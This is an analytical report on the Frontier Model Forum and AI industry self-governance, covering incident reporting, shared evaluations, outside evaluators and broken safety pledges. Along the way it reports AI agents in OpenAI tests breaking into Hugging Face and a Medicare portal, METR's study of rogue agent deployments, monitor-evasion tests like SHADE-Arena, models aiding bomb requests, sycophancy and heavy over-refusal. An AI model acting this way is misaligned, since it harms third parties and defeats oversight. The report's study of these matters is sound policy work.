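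Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under these laws or a similar one in Illinois. All three laws define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. The breach caused none of the harm that three of those categories require, which ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

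The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might qualify as deception, depending on how the term is defined. It arguably happened outside such a test, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and did not expect an attack on a real company. They considered the risk condition the hardest to satisfy, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They were writing in July, before OpenAI published its technical findings, so a regulator with all the facts might decide otherwise.

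They also object that the definition makes the duty to report depend on answers that a report is supposed to help find. A company often cannot know whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, until somebody has investigated. The laws also require little more in a report than a date and a short summary.

The Medicare breach seems to fit the definition even less well, since it injured nobody. If SB 53 had applied, and the 15 days had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. Under a 72-hour limit, the deadline would have been 15 August. But the report would have gone to an American state, so it would have helped Australia only if that state had passed it on.

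| Channel | What prompts a report | Who receives it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF exchange | A member's own decision | The other members | None published |
| OpenAI's disclosure system | A flag from an employee, then the company's decision | The public | 6 or 12 business days, none for complex cases |
| OECD monitor | News coverage | The public | None |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state | 15 days |
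| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident | The state | 72 hours |

These channels can easily miss an event. If it injures nobody, embarrasses the developer and goes unnoticed by the press, people outside the company may never hear of it.

### Would a broader duty make companies less candid?

The FMF warned in May against closing that gap with broad reporting laws. It argued that companies share candidly only while they trust that a warning will not lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial loss. If telling other members about a flaw also created a duty to report it, companies would tell them less. Broad definitions would bury serious cases under trivial ones, and vague definitions would lead each company to report different things. Short deadlines would produce unreliable reports, because a company may need weeks to find an incident's cause. The FMF also pointed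 out that requiring companies to send reports does not give the recipient the staff to act on them.

The Medicare case supports that last point. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the agency then took four days to confirm the flaw. A legal duty to send the email sooner would not have made anyone open it sooner, but a duty to use a proper channel might have.

The fear of penalties is also reasonable. When OpenAI told Australia about the breach, the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the company had committed a crime. Another developer with a similar incident might conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem, but they treat it as a reason to make reporting mandatory. They argue that while reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that do not, and that a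 duty on every developer would remove this disadvantage.

The German wiki incident is the clearest evidence against relying on voluntary channels. It harmed no one physically and was arguably not a security breach, so under the FMF's scheme it belonged with the near misses that companies should share by choice. OpenAI chose not to tell the public. It may have told the other members in confidence, and if so the FMF's system worked as intended for the six of them, but the wiki's owners, other developers and governments got no information from it.

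Much of the FMF's case concerns how a government should write a reporting law, and Arnold and Llerena accept a good deal of it. They would let a company send a brief first notice and give the details after it has dealt with the emergency. They would also keep trade secrets confidential and let companies combine or anonymise some reports. But they want the duty to report to cover unreleased models, and to cover surprising events that reveal a new danger or a security failure, even if no one is hurt. The Hugging Face and Medicare agents were both running inside OpenAI's own tests.

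A law can also protect the companies that report. Aviation's confidential system protects most pilots who admit an honest mistake from punishment, and Australia may try something similar. A parliamentary committee recommended limiting the use of a developer's voluntary disclosures in enforcement action against it, and a government review of the breach recommended exploring such protections. The government accepted the review's 18 recommendations and announced on 10 November that it would require all frontier AI companies operating in Australia to report incidents rapidly. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the announcement did not mention the protections or define "incident" and "rapidly".

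OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report. Two of the FMF's founders therefore support at least one kind of mandate. Saying so before anyone has drafted the law commits them to little, but it fits the theory, because a company that expects to report anyway is better off if its rivals have to do the same.

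## The record in AI: shared evaluations and safety research

In 2026 several developers learned only after the fact that their agents would break into other people's computer systems. Evaluation is meant to reveal such dangers earlier. Companies can share this work by publishing their methods, which reveals little about any one model, or by building a common set of test questions. They can also let outsiders, even competitors, test their models, though this risks the publication of unfavorable results.

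One stated aim of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is to "enable independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety". So far it has mostly published methods. It has helped pay for some test questions, but it does not appear to have published a test result for any named model.

### Published methods

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the fullest account of how members look for dangerous abilities and describes three types of assessment.

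A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one that its developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can infer that it is safe too. This is quick, but it works only when the new model is no more capable than the older one.

In a bottleneck assessment, a developer looks for the skill that an attacker lacks. If experts believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they cannot do the laboratory work, the developer tests whether its model can guide a novice through it. If the model can't, that obstacle remains even if everyone has the model.

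In a threat simulation, two groups of novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps of an attack, one group with the model and one without. If 5 of 50 succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the model seems to have tripled their chances. If only 8 succeed with it, the difference could easily be luck, so a developer needs a large study to rule out a modest effect.

Outsiders can repeat some of this testing. The FMF names LAB-Bench and WMDP as public benchmarks for biology. LAB-Bench covers practical research tasks, and WMDP tests knowledge that might interest an attacker. Anyone can put these questions to a public model. But the model may refuse a question it could have answered, and the FMF advises testers to distinguish refusals from a lack of ability. Outsiders struggle to do this because usually only the developer can switch off the safeguards. A threat simulation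 also requires volunteers, experts and a lot of time.

The FMF based its account mainly on its members' practices but wrote it as a view of the whole field, without describing any one company. Readers can therefore learn what careful testing involves, but not whether Google or Meta did it. The account also doesn't cover how to judge a model's alignment, meaning whether the model is inclined to behave as its developer intends. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal had an alignment problem.

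The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had published three more technical reports by August 2025, on risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, according to its list. The last, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), includes a type of review in which outsiders check a developer's safety claims by a different method from the developer's. That is more demanding than repeating the same test, which could repeat the same mistake. The FMF published only one more technical report in the following year.

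Written methods are most useful to a developer that has just begun testing. They are also what leading companies lose the least by sharing, since rivals learn little about their products from them. Showing that a method works is harder than writing it down. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, has not yet tested whether different assessors using its new scale for rating jailbreaks give the same jailbreak similar ratings, or whether the ratings match real differences in risk.

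### Common test questions

The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the test sets that the FMF has helped bring about. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, built it to test whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the funding came through the AI Safety Fund, a research fund connected with the FMF. It also mentions a benchmark for bacterial threats.

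The engineering consortium MLCommons has gone further towards a common test. Volunteers from companies and universities developed its AILuminate benchmark, which MLCommons released in December 2024 and supports with its members' dues. The benchmark tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts across twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Other AI models classify each answer as safe or unsafe, and the chatbot's grade depends on how its share of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference system. MLCommons keeps about half of the 24,000 prompts secret.

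AILuminate measures how a chatbot responds to a risky request. The FMF's main concern is what the model could do for an attacker who had got past its safeguards, which AILuminate does not measure. A chatbot that refused every question about viruses could earn a high grade and still be dangerous if someone jailbroke it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and on 27 August they published the results. Both companies had helped found the FMF, but they arranged the tests between themselves. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) thank people at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an outside testing group, for making the exercise possible.

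Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so the filters would not block the other's tests.

Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user in more than a thousand invented conversations with each model, starting from 250 prepared instructions. A second copy of Claude then scored the models' behaviour, usually without being told which model it was scoring. Researchers also read some of the conversations.

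The testers found no severely misaligned model from either company. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who wanted recipes for bombs or advice on planning terrorist attacks. The testers had given these models general instructions that encouraged them to comply, and after that a plain request was usually enough. Every model except o3 was somewhat prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with or praising a user too readily. Some encouraged users who appeared to be delusional.

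OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions. OpenAI's models refused fewer, but more of their answers were false.

Anthropic and OpenAI were fairly candid. Bowman and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, and OpenAI reported that Claude handled conflicting instructions better than OpenAI's models. However, the companies showed each other the results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

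But neither company thought the results good enough for precise comparisons. Anthropic's test software used a format unfamiliar to OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o and o3 made errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations. OpenAI had built some of its tests from weaknesses that people had found in its own models, so those tests could easily have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic also could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning.

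The exercise also carried little commercial risk. Both companies had already released all of the models, so a bad result could not delay a launch, and OpenAI had replaced its leading models with GPT-5 by the time the results came out. The exercise is therefore good evidence that rivals can test each other, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so before a product launch.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have repeated their joint tests. Bowman and colleagues expected such work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and testers have to learn to use unfamiliar models. They thought it would be easier to publish the tests and let others run them. OpenAI found the tests fairly simple to run, but wanted more standard tools next time. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests because of a dispute over terms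 of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

OpenAI suggested that independent evaluators could supply the standard tools. An industry body could do this too, and could also negotiate the terms of access once for all its members, so that each pair of companies wouldn't have to negotiate separately.

### Outside evaluators

Organisations outside the industry bodies do most of the shared testing of actual models. Two of them, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology), are government bodies funded by taxpayers. In late 2024, when both were called AI Safety Institutes, they jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They could do so because the companies had agreed.

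METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers are at risk of losing control of their AI agents. Donations pay for most of its work, and the donors include charitable foundations and the UK AI Security Institute. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from the employees of frontier developers. However, the companies give it a large amount of free use of their models, which it needs for its research and tests.

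Some evaluators are businesses. Gray Swan, a security start-up, sells testing and protection to AI developers, and Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. Such firms can bring skills a developer lacks, but they have a reason to keep their customers happy.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing to an industry-wide inspection so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human knowing or permitting it. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down.

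This goes well beyond anything the FMF has published on its members. Four of the FMF's six members took part, and none of the four could veto the report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements.

But METR admits that it did not design the exercise to hold companies firmly to account. Any participant could leave without the public knowing until it approved what METR could reveal, so readers cannot know whether a company left because its results were alarming. Participants could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relations with them.

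Those choices are understandable for an organisation that has no legal right to enter. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also keeps its grades from the public, but every chief executive in its industry sees them. METR gave each participant a private report, and no company had to explain its results to the others at a meeting.

Companies have since begun to negotiate the terms of access. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic then became more flexible and set out three levels of access.

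| Level | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | Its findings without approval, but with redactions that it can dispute in public | None named |
| Highest | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Much the same as at the middle level | METR |

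Six METR employees now have access to Anthropic's hardware and office space. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions about its risks, incidents and practices.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it will not publish some safety-relevant information because it is commercially sensitive or could help an attacker. It therefore wants evaluators to see that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. It also says that an evaluator should not own Anthropic shares.

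Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and can decide how many there are, and each additional one increases the risk of a leak. METR reports that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reasonably worry about leaks, as a club worries about crowding, but that worry also gives it a convenient reason to admit only the evaluators it likes.

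### What METR saw and the public did not

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff had worked with the company's internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

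METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, though it was very unsure of that number too. Staff polls at Anthropic suggested far more, with some employees saying they thought the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company.

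Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had seen no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion. Other researchers could have contributed most on this question, but they cannot examine the evidence.

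Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He added that this project was separate from the new arrangement for embedded evaluators. That arrangement limits redactions more tightly, so the next report may be fuller.

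METR has publicly criticized Anthropic despite receiving access from the company. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In November, METR compared the public version of a later risk report with a private one and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers could not have discovered this from the public version alone. METR gave them a reliable warning, but they saw little of the evidence behind it.

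### The AI Safety Fund

Three months after the FMF's launch, its four founding companies and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund to pay for independent research. The philanthropists were Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded Skype. Together, the companies and philanthropists contributed more than $10 million, but the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* does not say how much each gave.

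The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024) calls Meridian the fund's independent administrator. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over managing the fund.

In December 2025, a second round of grants gave eleven organisations more than $5 million in total, a little under half a million dollars each on average. Recipients included Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and Morgan State University, which is comparing how well people handle cyberattacks with and without AI. The fund received more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, so about one in ten succeeded. Some of the rejected proposals may have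 been poor, but researchers clearly wanted to do more of this work than the fund could pay for.

The fund was also slow. It had asked for these proposals in late 2024, about a year before the announcement. Meridian's closure may explain part of the delay, and some projects may have begun earlier, but the leading models changed several times in that year.

There is no sign of later donations to the fund. Amazon and Meta have joined the FMF since the fund began, but neither is among its named donors. In December 2025 the FMF still gave the total as over $10 million and planned to spend the remainder on narrow projects on urgent problems. The fund looks more like a one-time donation than a continuing supply of research, which would need members to pay in regularly.

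Other sources of money are larger. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times the fund's original total, with none of it from AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute started a research fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, so some FMF members also support a shared research fund run by a government.

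The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. The whole AI Safety Fund is about 0.2% of that. The comparison is rough, because most of OpenAI's research was not about safety and the fund did not have to train large models. Even so, the fund is too small to have been a real sacrifice for any of the four companies.

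A small fund can still pay for something no company would have built. The Virology Capabilities Test is probably the best example, since developers and outsiders can both use its results. An independent test is also more credible than one a developer wrote for its own model.

That independence is less complete than it was. SecureBio, which received money from the fund, is now reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, received a grant in December 2025. Anthropic helped pay for the fund, and the trade body that now manages it answers to a board of company representatives. Nothing suggests that a grant has influenced a review, and the companies' money was mixed with the philanthropists'. But an evaluator that hopes for another grant has some reason not to offend the trade body's members. An independent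 administrator, which the fund had until 2025, would reduce this problem.

### Research that companies release by themselves, and research they keep

Companies also publish safety research on their own. Anthropic has released several of its tests for anyone to use. One of them, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful one, and measures whether the model can complete both without a monitoring system detecting the harmful one. OpenAI regularly publishes results from some of its safety tests.

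Designing a test for misbehaviour involves many choices, and Bowman and colleagues think no single team can explore all the useful ideas. If Anthropic releases a test, others may improve it or find its flaws at no cost to Anthropic. This is one reason some safety research appears without a consortium, in addition to the advantages for a company's products and reputation.

An industry body has more to offer where companies do safety work but don't publish it. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that companies such as Anthropic do a significant part of alignment testing internally, and that much of it is published only after long delays or not at all. They think this slows the exchange of ideas and leaves companies with blind spots. Two developers may each spend months discovering the same flaw in the same method, and a smaller developer may never hear of it.

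Secrecy may do more damage when a science is young. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people have begun to talk about auditing AI companies before there is anything definite to audit. An accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on a company's tests may only mean that training taught the model how to pass them. Cotra thinks that until there are agreed standards, outsiders need to see the evidence itself and not just an evaluator's verdict, because researchers need that evidence to develop the standards.

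The usual reply is that some findings are too dangerous to publish, and in the clearest cases this is right. When Bowman and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 had produced instructions for turning anthrax into a weapon, they left out the steps. Readers lost nothing they needed, since they could still see that the model had complied and how the tester had got it to do so.

Anthropic's redactions in November are harder to judge, because the informative details were also the dangerous ones. Readers cannot assess whether progress will keep accelerating without knowing what is causing it, but that knowledge might help another company accelerate too. McCandlish's argument is therefore serious. But he also gave commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell which deletions protected the public and which protected Anthropic's lead. The company could label each deletion with its reason and let METR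 say whether it agreed.

For many other findings, the FMF's confidential exchange is a sensible compromise. A company that discovers how a model evades a monitor could tell the other five members without telling attackers. The exchange does not work for research that reveals how to build more capable models faster, because the other members are among the companies best able to use it.

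## Compliance studies: whether members keep their promises

To join the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It also needs a record of safety, which according to the FMF's *Membership* page means publicly acknowledging the risks of frontier models, publishing guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and supporting outside evaluations and independent research. It must also be willing to take part in the FMF's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

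The most demanding criterion requires a company to give evidence that it reviews the safety of its models and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". This rules out a company that would release a model regardless of its test results, but a company can meet the criterion without ever having delayed a release.

### Getting in and staying in

The FMF's public documents on membership and governance contain nothing about checking on members after they join, penalising them or expelling them. Its private agreements with members may cover these matters.

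The FMF's published criteria govern which companies can join, not whether they can remain members. The criteria help the FMF choose careful companies, but a company could publish safety guidelines, join, and withdraw the guidelines a year later without breaking any published rule.

Only the funding promise has a stated length. If the four founders made it when the FMF began in July 2023, it expired for them in July 2026, while Amazon and Meta would be bound until May 2027.

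The FMF has published no review of its members' conduct, so the evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises comes from outsiders, who compare those promises with what the companies have disclosed.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models, share information about risks and report publicly on safety. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on how well they kept the commitments.

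The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the companies' promise to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, became three indicators: whether a company had cybersecurity measures for the weights, whether it had a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and whether it limited access to the staff who needed it. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

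Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement. For instance, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children". Meta earned that point by working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

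The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. The FMF's six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The FMF's members are six of the seven early signers, so the gap between early and late signers is mostly a gap between members and nonmembers. The seventh early signer, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for the later group.

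The 34-point gap between members and nonmembers does not show that joining the FMF makes companies keep their promises. Amazon and Meta had been members for only about seven months when the scoring period ended, and the FMF admits companies that already publish safety guidelines. Wang and colleagues also gave some companies a point for membership itself, which they counted as evidence of sharing information about risks, but that accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the gap. A larger problem is that some nonmembers build few models of their own, so parts of the commitments hardly applied to them.

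Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The higher figure cannot be right, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds, which limits the average to 21%. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

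By contrast, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Companies kept their promises best where doing so helped them sell a product, as the theory of public goods would suggest.

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and they have some reason not to disclose how they guard their model weights. The scores can also be too high, since a company earned the point even if it would have done the same without a promise. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them and require companies to report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

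### Later scorecards

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies made a more specific promise to develop safety frameworks for managing severe risks. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, at least eight developers had done so. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new frameworks from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, so all six members of the FMF had published one.

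The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades companies more broadly. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the nine.

| Company | FMF member | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Published framework |
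|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | No | D | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | No | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | No |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F | No |

Members again did better than nonmembers, but of the eight companies that appeared in both editions, four received a lower grade the second time and only Meta improved. According to the summary of the earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

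Most of the index measures disclosure. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public documents and cannot check companies' claims independently, so it has to assume that official reports are true. The index also includes results from some outside safety tests. Two of its indicators are not good tests of whether a company keeps its promises. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

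The reviewers found that companies' frameworks rarely gave a measurable threshold for strengthening safeguards. OpenAI's leaders could override its safety advisers, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a launch against its executives' wishes. xAI had no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Promises this vague are hard to break, so the number of published frameworks is weak evidence of how companies will behave when safety conflicts with a launch.

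Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's survey in 2026. xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, did not. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add the safety controls they need. That may explain some of Mistral's low grade, but not why Mistral has no published framework. Axios also noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

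### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. The promise applied regardless of what other developers did, until Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026.

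The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

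Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its test results were too ambiguous for that. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Some safeguards the old policy called for might also have been impossible without government help.

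Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, and it reports on risk every three to six months. It also promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can contain the risk as well as they do.

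Anthropic can easily escape the second of these promises, because one careless competitor is enough to release it. Suppose five rivals are about to build highly capable models, and each has an independent 80% chance of showing that it has contained the risk. All five will then succeed only about a third of the time. An industry body could help by checking its members' safeguards and giving each member evidence about the others. But the FMF could not do this for xAI or DeepSeek, which are not members, and Anthropic could point to either of them as its reason to carry on.

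Many critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless. One of the institute's reviewers argued that Anthropic had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought the policy had been weak from the start because it focused on future catastrophes instead of the harm chatbots already do. She says in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

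On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that starts from the company's own warnings about self-improving AI. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the statement's conclusion that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The center accuses Anthropic of racing to build such AI first, undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its interests. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

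More than 1,000 people have signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They include Nobel laureates and, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported, both people who want AI development to slow down and people who want it to speed up. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that a company cannot convincingly call itself safe while weakening its earlier commitments. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) rightly notes that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

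Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered similar criticism in October. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises his reply, in which he listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying the release of its Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agreed that these were large sacrifices, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

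Anthropic changed its promise openly, before the promise had required a pause, which is better than breaking it in secret. But the difference is small for people who relied on the promise. An unconditional pledge to pause is most valuable when competitors are pressing ahead, and Anthropic decided it could not keep one in that situation. The company also remains free to change its rules again. It had issued four more versions by 8 July, according to the changelog in the latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

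The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Those three companies and Anthropic all belong to the FMF, and there is no public sign that it objected. All four may still meet its criterion on delaying launches, which requires only that a safety review might lead to a delay.

### What an industry body could do to a member

If the FMF decided that a member had broken a promise, its mildest response would be a private warning. This might work if the company's leaders did not know about the problem, but a warning is more persuasive when something worse will follow. The company would also have a representative on the board that issued the warning.

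The FMF could then stop sending the company confidential information. A leading developer has its own security researchers and would probably manage without most of it. If it missed a warning and an attacker exploited a serious flaw, the punishment would fall on the people harmed. The FMF could avoid this by still sending safety warnings but withholding what members learn about rivals that copy their models, which matters more to a company's profits. The other members would still lose out if the company responded by withholding its own discoveries.

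Publishing a company's violations could hurt it more, because companies care about their reputations with customers, investors and the people they want to hire. Wildeford adds that courts often judge whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do, so a public finding that a developer had ignored common practice could help someone suing it. But he thinks companies can abandon commitments with little immediate consequence unless governments and the public keep watching. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and the state of the world.

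Anthropic's share sale is a poor test of how much bad publicity hurts a company. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, a record, the day after the critics' statement, so investors had little time to react. They may also have thought dropping the pledge would be good for profits.

Expulsion sounds more severe, and some other trade associations have used it. Lenox and Nash found that the programmes with a history of expelling members avoided attracting the dirtiest firms. The FMF would find expulsion harder to use, because it has only six members and offers them much less than INPO offers its members, who risk losing their insurance if they leave.

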